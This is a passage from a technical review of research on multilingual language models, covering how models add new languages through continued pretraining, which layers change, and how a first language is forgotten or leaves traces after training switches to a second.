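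The studies also differ in the layers they measured and in how much alignment varied between models. Holmström and colleagues used each model's highest ILO in any layer, and their models ranged from almost no mixing (0.09) to extensive mixing (0.70). Von Rad and colleagues' models all reached high alignment somewhere in the network. If transfer depends on whether languages come together at all, doing so three layers earlier might not matter. This explanation is uncertain because ILO usually peaks in the middle third of a network, which overlaps with the layers that the tokenizers changed. Researchers could compare both sets of measures on the same models by computing ILO for von Rad and colleagues' published checkpoints and training those checkpoints on English tasks.

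For now, the correlation supports using ILO to predict which models are likely to perform well across languages. The experiments show that raising alignment does not guarantee better transfer, but they don't show that a model can transfer well without alignment. In mOthello, only models with well-aligned representations transferred.

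## What changes inside a trained model when a new language is added?

Most of the models discussed so far learned their languages together. But developers often take a model already trained mainly on English and add a language by continued pretraining, as Oji and colleagues did with Persian. If the middle layers already contain a shared concept space, the model might only have to learn to map the new language's words into and out of that space.

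To test this idea, it helps to ask separately where the weights change most, where the representations change most, and which changes affect what the model can do, because the answers can differ. For example, if a weight multiplies a value that is always 0 for English text, raising the weight from 1 to 5 has no effect on English. If the value were 100, raising the weight by 0.1 would increase the result by 10.

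### New tokens for a new language

The original tokenizer may split words of the new language into many pieces, which the early layers then have to put back together. In an example from *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026), the tokenizer splits *Layla* into *L*, *ay* and *la*. The model has assembled *Lay* by the first layer and the whole name by the fifth. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes the same process in a small model processing Arabic, where it happened in the layers up to layer 3.

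Developers can keep the old tokenizer, add tokens to it or replace it. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) favors adding tokens when the model should keep its original languages. Each new token needs a vector for input and a list of weights in the output layer, and these have to start somewhere. A simple choice is the average of the *n* existing vectors:

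$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

*Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026) uses this average for Amharic and Tigrinya. All the new tokens start with the same vector, so the model can't tell them apart until it is trained further. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) surveys more informed methods, such as WECHSEL, which uses bilingual dictionaries to start each token near words with a similar meaning. *Defragmenting Language Models* derives the new vector from the hidden state at which the model has finished assembling the word. *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion* copies part of the vector from an English counterpart and keeps that part shared throughout training. In a similar experiment by Gaber and colleagues with copies of English, partly sharing the vectors made facts transfer much better.

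Some developers train the new tokens' vectors alone before changing anything else. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) did this on about 3 billion tokens of text, 90 percent in Indian languages and 10 percent in English. The English text kept the old tokens competing with the new ones for probability.

*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used 600 billion tokens for the same step. This recovered most of the performance the model had lost when its tokenizer changed, but recovering the rest required training the whole model. New words can apparently connect to a fixed network quite well, though not completely.

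### Where the weights change most

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, trained a small Qwen model on 200,000 Tibetan texts. (The paper calls the model Qwen2.5-3B in some places and Qwen3-4B in others.) For each of 435 components, they measured the distance between the old and new weights:

$$d = \lVert W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \big(w_i^{\text{new}} - w_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2}$$

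The median distance was 0.89 and the largest was 28.6. The token vectors and the output layer changed most, followed by feed-forward matrices in the middle-to-late layers, particularly layers 21 to 23.

This ranking partly reflects matrix size, because the distance adds up changes over all of a matrix's entries. If every entry changes by the same amount, a matrix with 16 times as many entries has a distance four times as large. The token vectors and the output layer are very large matrices, since they have a row for every token. Dividing each distance by the square root of the number of entries would make the comparison fairer.

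*Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a tiny English model trained further on German or Finnish. The token vectors changed far more than the layers above them, as measured by cosine similarity.

Large changes to token vectors need not harm other languages. An English prompt doesn't contain Tibetan tokens, so their input vectors have no effect on how the model processes it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the model still performed as well in its other languages, so their measurements can't show which changes were harmful. The model learned only limited Tibetan. Its perplexity fell from 2.98 to 1.61, but its translations from Chinese scored 4.3 out of 100 on chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. The tokenizer already covered Tibetan script, so the experiment doesn't show what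 happens when a model also needs new tokens.

### Where the representations change most

*Tracing Multilingual Representations* compares a model's internal features before and after further training. A transcoder is a small network that imitates a feed-forward block using a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and every later one:

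$$\hat m_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\ell'}$$

Here $z_\ell$ contains the strengths of the features that read from layer ℓ, and $\hat m_{\ell'}$ approximates the feed-forward output at layer ℓ′.

The researchers trained copies of a 12-layer model further on Arabic, Chinese or German. They then adapted the transcoder to each copy and computed the cosine similarity between the old and new versions of each feature. The features changed most in the late layers and hardly at all in layer 0. In the last layer, the features that changed a lot raised the probability of words in the language the copy was further trained on.

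That last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the large changes to token vectors in the Tibetan experiment, because the transcoder describes feed-forward blocks, not the table of token vectors. The 12-layer model had also been trained on all three languages from the start, with a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each, so its processing of input text needed less change. The experiment therefore shows how a model improves in a language it has already learned, and the late changes may not be typical of a new language. Additional training of the transcoder itself could also account for some of the difference.

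*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) compared hidden states before and after fine-tuning for translation and found the largest changes in the middle layers. Similarity, measured with SVCCA, was lowest at layer 12, at 0.91. SVCCA ignores differences that a rotation can remove, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations* describes many of the late changes it found as small rotations or rescalings. The two methods could therefore rank the layers of the same model differently. Neither result shows which changes the model needs.

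### Which changes matter

Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, tested this by undoing changes in selected layers. They continued pretraining Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, on up to 25 billion tokens in 32 languages from five families. They then mixed the old and new weights of one group of layers, *G*:

$$\theta_G(\alpha) = \theta_G^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\theta_G^{\text{new}} - \theta_G^{\text{old}}\big)$$

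All other layers kept their new weights. Within the group, α sets how much of each weight change remains, from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1. For example, if training changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, α = 0.25 gives 0.51.

The researchers tested the mixtures on Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages. Before the additional training, the model averaged 69.9 percent in the languages used for that training, so it could already read them. Afterward it averaged 60.2 percent, even though it had become better at predicting text in each language. Most of this loss came from the 19 middle layers. As α for these layers rose from 0 to 1, accuracy fell steadily by a total of 7.69 percentage points.

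Because the middle group was much larger than the other two, Ahuja and Blevins also restored the old weights in six layers at a time. The table shows the change compared with keeping all the new weights. Layers are counted from 0.

| Layers restored | Belebele (percentage points) | Translation (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.3 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.8 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.5 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.3 |
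| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.5 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.0 |

Restoring the late layers made translation much worse but hardly affected reading comprehension. This fits the idea that late layers turn a shared representation into words of a particular language. Updates to the middle layers mostly harmed comprehension.

With this method, as with layer swapping in the LMU model, old layers may not work well next to new ones. Restoring layers 27 to 32 did more than twice as much damage as restoring layers 28 to 33, although the two sets share five layers. Restoring layers 10 to 15 harmed translation into English in every family, but restoring all 19 middle layers slightly improved it. Some of the damage in the table therefore probably comes from mismatched layers rather than from losing what a layer had learned.

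Ahuja and Blevins then trained a separate model for each language family, with and without freezing layers 10 to 15. Average Belebele accuracy was 71.1 percent with freezing and 69.6 percent without. Freezing made the models slightly worse at predicting text in the training languages (perplexity of 7.56, compared with 7.30 without freezing).

The unfrozen family models lost almost nothing compared with the original 69.9 percent. They trained at a lower learning rate than the model for all 32 languages, and for at most a third as many steps. Harm in the middle layers may therefore depend on how intensively a model trains.

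Freezing layers didn't help translation in the same way. The researchers froze layers 5 to 10 for that test because restoring them had improved translation, but the models with frozen layers did worse than ordinary ones in three of the five families. The other layers may adapt differently when they have to work around frozen ones.

### Training only the early and late layers

In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025), Owodunni and Kumar based a training method, LayRA, on the three-stage picture of multilingual processing. They added Galician, Swahili or Urdu to Llama 3.1 8B, using about 1.2 billion tokens of each and no text in the original languages. LayRA trains only the first ten and last two of the model's 32 layers, along with the token vectors and the output layer.

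Within the selected layers, it uses low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. These leave a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + AB$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, *A* and *B* together contain 65,536 trainable numbers at the rank LayRA uses, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Training fewer numbers limits both how much the model can learn and how much it can forget.

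The table shows accuracy on XCOPA, a test in which the model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects. Guessing would score 50 percent. Each of the three new-language columns shows accuracy after training on that language. The English and Spanish columns show averages over the three models.

| Training | Swahili | Galician | Urdu | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 57.6 | 58.8 | 87.0 | 81.4 |
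| All weights | 66.8 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 74.0 | 59.3 |
| Adapters in every layer | 66.2 | 62.2 | 59.4 | 86.3 | 74.1 |
| LayRA | 64.6 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 86.3 | 74.4 |

The models learned about as much as with full training and kept far more of their English and Spanish. But adapters in every layer did almost as well, so on this test most of the benefit came from the adapters and little from the choice of layers. When the new language was Urdu or Galician, LayRA had a somewhat larger advantage over ordinary adapters on XNLI, the inference test, averaging 0.8 and 0.7 percentage points respectively across all languages tested. Owodunni and Kumar chose the number of layers by testing different combinations on Swahili, one of the three languages they report.

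*Enemray* (2026) uses the same choice of layers for Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic, training 12 of a model's 42 layers during continued pretraining. Later instruction tuning updates every layer, so we can't tell from the finished model whether training the outer layers alone would be enough.

Yoo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ELO*, went further by taking out the model's first and last layers and joining them into a small model with the original token vectors and output layer. They trained the two layers on text that was 90 percent Korean or Japanese and 10 percent English, then put them back and briefly trained the whole model so that its parts would fit together. In Llama 3.1 8B, this took 3.5 hours for Korean, compared with 19.8 for full training.

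The results for Korean were mixed. On LogicKor, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, ELO scored 7.76 and full training 7.31. On KoBEST, a set of language comprehension tasks, ELO scored 60.8 and full training 66.1. Scores on a multiple-choice test of English knowledge fell slightly with both methods, from 68.1 percent to 66.7 with ELO and 67.5 with full training.

Yoo and colleagues also tried detaching other layers. Training layers 16 and 17 gave a LogicKor score of 5.47, and training layers 8 and 24 gave 5.00. The design of the detached model favors the outer layers, so this is weaker evidence of their importance than it appears. The first layer normally receives token vectors and the last layer normally feeds the output layer, but layers 16 and 17 would be taking on these roles for the first time.

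ELO also needed the brief training of the whole model. Without it, the LogicKor score was 4.5, below the 6.03 of Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The middle layers could change during that step, so the ELO results don't show that Korean can be added while the middle layers stay fixed. Training on instructions also contributed a lot. In an earlier version of Llama, it raised the score from 2.32 to 5.86 without any continued pretraining, while ELO with 10 gigabytes of text reached 6.18.

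LayRA and ELO partially test whether a new language can use existing middle layers. Models trained with LayRA improve in Swahili and Galician while those layers stay frozen, so the layers don't have to change for the model to learn. But successfully training certain parts of a model doesn't prove that the new language naturally belongs there. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adapting a model from Indonesian to four related languages on a sentiment task. Training only the attention heads that the model already used for the task worked well, but training other heads sometimes gave equally good results in the new languages. The main disadvantage of training the other heads was that the model forgot more. A network can apparently learn with capacity it wasn't using, so testing what a model retains may reveal more about a component's role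 than testing what it learns.

### Why developers keep some English in the mixture

LayRA limits forgetting without any old text, but it is more common to mix some old text in with the new. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English. *EstLLM* (2026) uses 35.7 billion tokens, which include Estonian, English, code and mathematics, and a short warm-up phase that makes the change less abrupt.

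In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) tested the effect of including English text in the training data when adapting a model to another language. They trained Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, either alone or with 20 percent English. Basque made up less than 0.005 percent of the model's original training data.

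They also designed Copain, a test of in-context learning, which is the ability to infer a task from examples in the prompt. The test contains almost no language. After seeing "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", the model should continue "19, 81, 88:" with 88, because each answer is the largest of the three numbers.

| Training on Basque | Basque perplexity | Basque tasks | Copain |
|---|---|---|---|
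| None | 23.64 | 27.4% | 44.7% |
| With English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| Without English | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| English in the first 1,000 steps only | 3.08 | 35.1% | 42.9% |
| Without English, averaged weights | 2.98 | 34.9% | 42.7% |
| Without English, adapters | 3.68 | 28.0% | 39.6% |

The models with and without English predicted Basque about equally well. But on the Basque tasks, which are multiple-choice questions with examples in the prompt, the model without English barely beat the 25.6 percent expected from guessing. Its Copain score had dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps of training and only partly recovered. The model with English gained 8 points of accuracy on the Basque tasks between steps 2,000 and 4,000, so the damage to the model without English was present well before it became visible on those tasks.

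Including English in only the first tenth of training was enough to prevent forgetting. This suggests that English mainly smooths the transition and isn't needed throughout training. English also mattered less where the transition was smaller. Llama 3.1 8B, which already predicted Basque fairly well, scored less than 1 point lower on the Basque tasks when trained without English. But English did not always prevent forgetting. In the Arabic and Indonesian experiments, Copain scores fell to between 31 and 33 percent even with English in the mixture.

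Elhady and colleagues connect the damage to a large shift in the weights. Without English, the weights were 7 times as far from their starting point after 100 steps as they were with English, and 15 times as far after 1,000. They moved further in the first 10 steps than the weights of the model trained with English did in the whole run. This is surprising because the learning rate was still warming up and, if it rose at a constant rate, had reached only 1 percent of its peak by step 10.

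To test whether the shift causes the damage, the researchers limited it by averaging the weights after every step:

$$\theta_t = 0.92\,\theta_{t-1} + 0.08\,\theta'_t$$

where $\theta'_t$ are the weights that an ordinary training step would produce. This worked about as well as adding English. Taken literally, however, the formula keeps 8 percent of each update, which should have almost the same effect as dividing the learning rate by 12.5. When the researchers actually divided the learning rate by 10, the model learned Basque poorly, with a perplexity of 8.29, and its Copain score was only 29.4 percent. Unless the averaging worked differently in practice, these results are hard to reconcile. The adapters also kept the shift small and preserved most of the in-context learning, but the model hardly improved on the Basque tasks. The benefit of English is therefore better established than the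 explanation through parameter shift.

A loss of in-context learning could also explain part of what Ahuja and Blevins found, because their comprehension test put two worked examples in each prompt. After continued pretraining on a mixture that was only about 3 percent English, accuracy in English fell from 81.3 to 67.4 percent, although the model had become slightly better at predicting English text. Average accuracy fell in every language family, by 6.6 to 12.3 points. A decline this broad looks more like damage to the ability to answer questions in this format than like the loss of particular languages. Running Copain on the models with restored layers would show whether the harmful middle-layer updates affect in-context learning.

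### Related languages and unfamiliar scripts

LayRA balanced learning and retention best with Galician, which is related to Spanish and Portuguese, two languages Llama already supported. Swahili also did well, although it isn't related to any of Llama's official languages. Urdu did worst, although Llama supports Hindi, which is closely related but has a different script. Owodunni and Kumar attribute Urdu's result to the tokenizer, which splits Urdu into many small pieces. Qwen 2.5 supports Arabic, whose script is similar to Urdu's, and adding Urdu to it caused less forgetting than adding Swahili did. This is evidence for their explanation, but Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways.

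*A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* tests the effect of script more directly. The researchers converted seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, to the Latin alphabet and trained small models on them from scratch. A translated sentence in the prompt then had more influence on the model's judgments about English grammar, and helpful influence grew more than harmful influence. Converting the script also changes how words split into tokens, so the experiment does not separate the effects of script and tokenization. It also did not add a new language to an already trained model.

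The early layers may have more to learn when a language is further from English. When Ahuja and Blevins restored the first nine layers of Gemma to their old weights, translation into English improved by 0.9 to 4.4 points for Slavic, Germanic and Romance languages. It got worse by 3.3 points for Indic languages and 1.7 for Austronesian ones, so the updates to these layers had helped with those languages. Script can't be the only reason, since most of the Austronesian languages use the Latin alphabet.

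Learning a language doesn't reliably help a model with related languages either. Ahuja and Blevins tested 22 languages left out of the additional training, such as Polish and Catalan. The model trained on all five families predicted text in these languages worse than before, and its comprehension score fell from 65.2 to 53.0 percent. Its score for translating them into English rose from 31.8 to 51.3 chrF, while its score in the other direction stayed at about 34. The gain in translation into English may come partly from learning the task, because the original Gemma scored only 28 even for Spanish.

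No study here combines a language that is new to the model, an unfamiliar script and frozen middle layers. Basque was almost absent from Llama 2's training data, but it uses the Latin alphabet, and no layers were frozen. In the Tibetan experiment the script was distant, but the tokenizer already covered it. A stronger test would add a language such as Amharic to a model that has hardly seen it, using new tokens and frozen middle layers, and compare the result with full training at the same perplexity.

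## What remains of a first language when training moves to a second?

A model that learns English and then trains only on German usually becomes very bad at English, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes weights that both languages use, and the loss on German text doesn't penalize changes that harm English. Developers who add a language to a large model therefore often keep some of the old text in the training data.

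A model that performs poorly in English after training on a second language may still have its English representations. The hidden state after *The cat* might encode everything it did before, even though the output layer now gives every English word a very low probability. To check, researchers examine the hidden states or measure how quickly the model relearns English. Psychologists call faster learning after apparent forgetting "savings", an effect that Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), savings can reveal memories that tests of recall miss.

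### Two early studies

Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, trained small masked language models on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese. They then trained the models on English sentences paired with translations into the first language, leaving out the translations in every other pass. These models were more accurate on English grammar than models that skipped the first stage, by about 5 percentage points after French or German, 1.5 after Japanese and 0.7 after Russian. Even with these gains, they scored between 53 and 61 percent on a test where guessing gets 50.

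English also affected the first language. Grammar scores at first rose in French and German and fell in Russian, but all three later moved back toward their original levels. Half of the training passes still included the first language, so the study couldn't show what happens when a language is removed from training altogether.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*. The human critical period is an early stage of life after which a second language becomes harder to learn. People who stop using their first language after this period rarely lose it, whereas young children can forget theirs completely. The researchers looked for both effects in models with about 130 million parameters, trained on 600 million tokens of English and as many of German or Finnish, with six passes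 over each.

Models that learned English after the other language did at least as well in English as models that learned both from the start. When English came first, the models forgot it rapidly after the switch and retained almost none of it by the end. Training on the first language for 48 passes instead of six didn't prevent a substantial loss, but continuing to mix that language into the second stage did.

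The researchers also restarted the learning rate at the switch, which is standard practice but makes the weights easier to change. They acknowledge that this could have contributed to the absence of critical-period effects.

### Protecting the first language with a penalty

Constantinescu and colleagues then made the models less flexible with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a penalty on changes to weights that matter for earlier learning. Suppose the first stage ends with weights θ\* that minimize the loss in the first language. Close to that point, the loss is roughly

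$$L_{\text{first}}(\theta) \approx L_{\text{first}}(\theta^*) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how sharply the loss rises when weight *i* changes. To calculate it, one samples tokens from the model's own predictions and averages the squared gradients. The formula ignores interactions between weights. EWC adds the sum to the loss in the second language:

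$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{second}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor of one half. If $F_i$ is 4, moving a weight by 0.1 costs 0.04λ. If $F_i$ is 0.01, the same change costs only 0.0001λ. Training on the second language therefore mainly changes weights that the first language doesn't depend on.

A strong EWC penalty kept the first language at its original level but raised the second language's loss by about 1.5, while a weak one let performance in the first language decline. For their main experiments, the researchers chose values of λ, the penalty's strength, at which the model performed about equally well in both languages. Longer training didn't remove the limit EWC placed on the second language.

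### Hidden or erased?

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched randomly between English and French sentences, then continued with English alone. When the model generated text freely, it stopped writing French well before step 100 (about 3 million tokens).

The model's French representations lasted longer. The researchers measured them by comparing the hidden state at the end of a French sentence with the hidden state after the same words in random order. If the two become similar, the model no longer distinguishes a sentence from a jumble. The similarity rose rapidly only after step 100. When the researchers resumed training on both languages from step 100, French recovered immediately, but it recovered much more slowly from later checkpoints. English and Turkish gave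 similar results.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how weights move. If every step pushes a weight in the same direction, it moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps, where η is the learning rate. Random fluctuations partly cancel out, so they move it only about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to cover a distance *D* is therefore

$$t_{\text{push}} \propto \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \propto \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

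With a third of the learning rate, a steady push takes three times as long and random drift takes nine times as long. The researchers confirmed both predictions with an artificial grammar from which they had deleted half the rules. The time the model took to stop using the deleted rules matched the prediction for a steady push, and the time it took to lose their representations matched the prediction for random drift. A pull toward the original weights, like EWC's but equally strong for every weight, could preserve the representations even though the model still stopped using the rules.

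The explanation is less certain for French, because the researchers used only one learning rate when they continued training the bilingual models. Those models had also learned their two languages together, and a model that learned them one after the other might lose the first at a different speed.

A model can even recover knowledge without relearning it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts about invented people and then on new facts only. When the new answers came from a limited part of the vocabulary, recall of old facts whose answers lay outside that part collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. Training had shifted all the hidden states in a common direction that favored the new answers, and subtracting this shift eliminated the collapse. Switching training to German also concentrates the correct answers in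 one part of the vocabulary, so a similar shift might hide the model's knowledge of English, but Palit and colleagues did not test languages.

### Traces of a lost language in speech models

The most detailed search for traces of a lost language, *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026), used speech-recognition models to model the experience of children who are adopted abroad and stop hearing their birth language. Text models may behave differently because they start from a table of token vectors, whereas the lowest layers of a speech model process sound, and languages share many acoustic features.

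Each model had a 12-layer encoder, which processes the sound, and a six-layer decoder, which writes the text. The researchers trained each model on one language and then switched abruptly to another, usually after 8,400 steps. They had about 1,000 hours of recordings in each of English, French and German. The model kept all its weights at the switch, and only the recordings and the tokenizer changed.

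Three models serve as comparisons for a model that switched from German to French: a German-only model, a French-only model, and a control that switched from English to French. The control is important because English and German are related, so training on English could by itself leave features that help with German.

By the end of training, the switched model predicted French tokens about as well as the French-only model did (93.6 versus 93.7 percent accuracy). To track its performance on German, the researchers connected its encoder to the decoder of the German-only model. Within 4,000 steps of the switch, accuracy fell to 25.9 percent, about the same as when the decoder received scrambled input. The old decoder could no longer use the encoder's output, but the encoder may still have held some information about German.

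To look inside the encoder, Plantinga and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They played 500 German recordings to each model and averaged the hidden states of each recording over time. At each layer, they calculated the cosine between every pair of recordings. The similarity of two models, ρ, is the rank correlation between their lists of cosines. Like CKA, this measure ignores rotations. The trace of German is then

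$$T = \frac{\rho(\text{switched}, \text{German-only}) - \rho(\text{French-only}, \text{German-only})}{1 - \rho(\text{French-only}, \text{German-only})}$$

For example, if the French-only model has a similarity of 0.50 to the German-only model and the switched model has 0.54, the trace is 0.04/0.50, or 8 percent.

Across four language switches, the average trace was 4 to 8 percent in layers 1 to 4 and close to zero in the other eight. In those early layers, it grew from about 4 percent to 8 percent as the first stage lengthened from 3,400 to 5,000 steps, peaked between 5,000 and 6,700, and had started to decline by 8,400. The exception was the switch from English to French, where the trace kept growing. The peak may also partly reflect the learning rate, which was still rising throughout the first stage, so models that switched later had also trained on their first language at higher learning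 rates.

Much of the trace may not have been specific to German. Measured on a slightly different scale, the trace leveled off at 8.3 percent in the switched model and 6.3 percent in the control, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Probes for individual speech sounds separated the two models better. Probes trained on layers 1 to 8 were more accurate for the switched model than for the control in all six language switches tested.

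### Faster relearning

Plantinga and colleagues also tested relearning by training the finished models on German. The switched model reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model and 12.8 percent fewer than the control. If the French-only model needed 1,000 steps, the switched model would need about 857 and the control about 983. Most of the reduction therefore came from the earlier training on German specifically. Because the control had a similar trace but relearned more slowly, the overall similarity of the hidden states is a poor guide to what helps with relearning.

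To find where the advantage came from, the researchers exchanged groups of encoder layers between the switched and French-only models. They briefly trained the combined models on French so that their parts would fit together, then had them relearn German. Exchanging layers 1 to 4 reduced the advantage most, which is causal evidence that the lowest layers contribute to relearning. The advantage is modest, since the switched model still needed about 86 percent as many steps as a model that had never learned German.

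*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) found no sign that longer training protects a first language. The researchers tested whether the hidden states of HuBERT, a model that learns from recordings without transcripts, could distinguish English sounds, such as the vowels in *dig* and *dog*. Models that had trained on English for longer tended to lose more of this ability when they switched to Japanese or French. Those that switched early improved, probably because they had learned so little that speech in any language helped. The test used only the ninth layer and didn't measure relearning, so it could have missed traces of English in lower layers.

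### Which layers change in a text model?

The table compares the hidden states of the tiny English model in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* before and after further training on German or Finnish. Each value is the average cosine between the hidden states of the same English sentences before and after that training, where 1 would mean no change in direction.

| Second language | Training | Token vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
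|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Ordinary | −0.13 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| German | With EWC | −0.12 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Finnish | Ordinary | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Finnish | With EWC | −0.10 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The large change in the token vectors seems to be the opposite of what happened in the speech models, possibly because this model uses the same vectors for input and output. Training on German lowers the output scores of English tokens, and with shared vectors, this also changes how the model represents those tokens as input.

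The experiment is too small to settle the question. The model had two layers and was trained on 2,490 sentences per language. The experiment included only one run per condition and 20 test sentences per language, and it didn't measure how well the model performed in either language. The high cosines in the two layers could also come from anisotropy. EWC hardly changed the hidden states, but the penalty may have been too weak, since it reduced movement in the weights it was meant to protect by only about 6 percent.

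### When the first language stays in the mixture

A less abrupt change can soften the disruption. The Beetle models test this with five exposure schedules:

| Schedule | English begins | How English is presented | English share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | at the start | constant 50 percent | 50% |
| Simultaneous | halfway | rises to 50 percent | 25% |
| Sequential | halfway | rises to 67 percent | 33.5% |
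| Classroom | at the start | in bursts | 20% |
| Late | after 80 percent of training | rises to 50 percent | 10% |

Salhan and colleagues measured the loss on 1,012 sentences with the same meaning in every language. When English arrived partway through training, loss in the first language jumped and then fell partway back. They report that it rose more with the two schedules that introduce English halfway than with the late one, and changed less with the classroom schedule. The disruption was greater for Chinese and Hindi than for Dutch and German.

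Salhan and colleagues interpret this as competition between languages for limited capacity. But the jump could also occur because the model starts assigning probability to English words. The recovery doesn't show whether knowledge was hidden or lost, because the model could relearn from the first-language text that remained. The amount of English may matter as well as its timing.

### Comparisons with people

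Oba and colleagues compare their models with human learners because French and German helped the models with English more than Russian and Japanese did, which roughly matches how difficult these languages are for English speakers. The match isn't exact, since Japanese is harder than Russian for English speakers but helped slightly more. The comparison also depends on English being as hard for speakers of each language as that language is for English speakers.

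Constantinescu and colleagues use their models to test the claim that any successful learner will develop a critical period. The results contradict that claim, at least if the models learned their first language well enough to count as successful. The results are only weak evidence that human critical periods are innate, since people could still develop one through experience. EWC broadly reproduced both effects, but the researchers imposed it from outside and don't present it as an account of how the brain works.

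Plantinga and colleagues instead argue that experience alone can produce some critical-period effects. They cite studies in which Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearned Korean sound contrasts unusually quickly. The adoptees in Sweden had no such advantage in Korean grammar, which fits the idea that low-level representations last longest. The speech models also reproduced this faster relearning, known as savings, without any built-in maturation.

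This doesn't directly contradict the earlier study, because a faint trace can survive even when a model can no longer use its first language. The speech models also showed no sign that a later start makes a second language harder to learn. The model that learned German first reached 80 percent accuracy in French in 30 percent fewer steps than the French-only model. Plantinga and colleagues accept that biological maturation may still matter in people. Their models switched between related European languages, whereas the adoptee studies they cite mostly involved Korean or Mandarin.

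Salhan and colleagues tested how well their models' word probabilities predicted the time that people reading English as a second language spent on each word. Models trained on schedules that introduced English later predicted reading times better than those trained on the balanced schedule, though the effect was weakest for Chinese readers. On English grammar, however, the balanced schedule did best among the models trained on 100 million tokens, averaging 61.6 percent compared with 56.3 percent for the next best. A schedule can therefore make a model's predictions more like a second-language reader's without making the model better at the language. They ran each configuration only once and caution that their schedules leave out much of human bilingualism, including conversation, feedback and social context.
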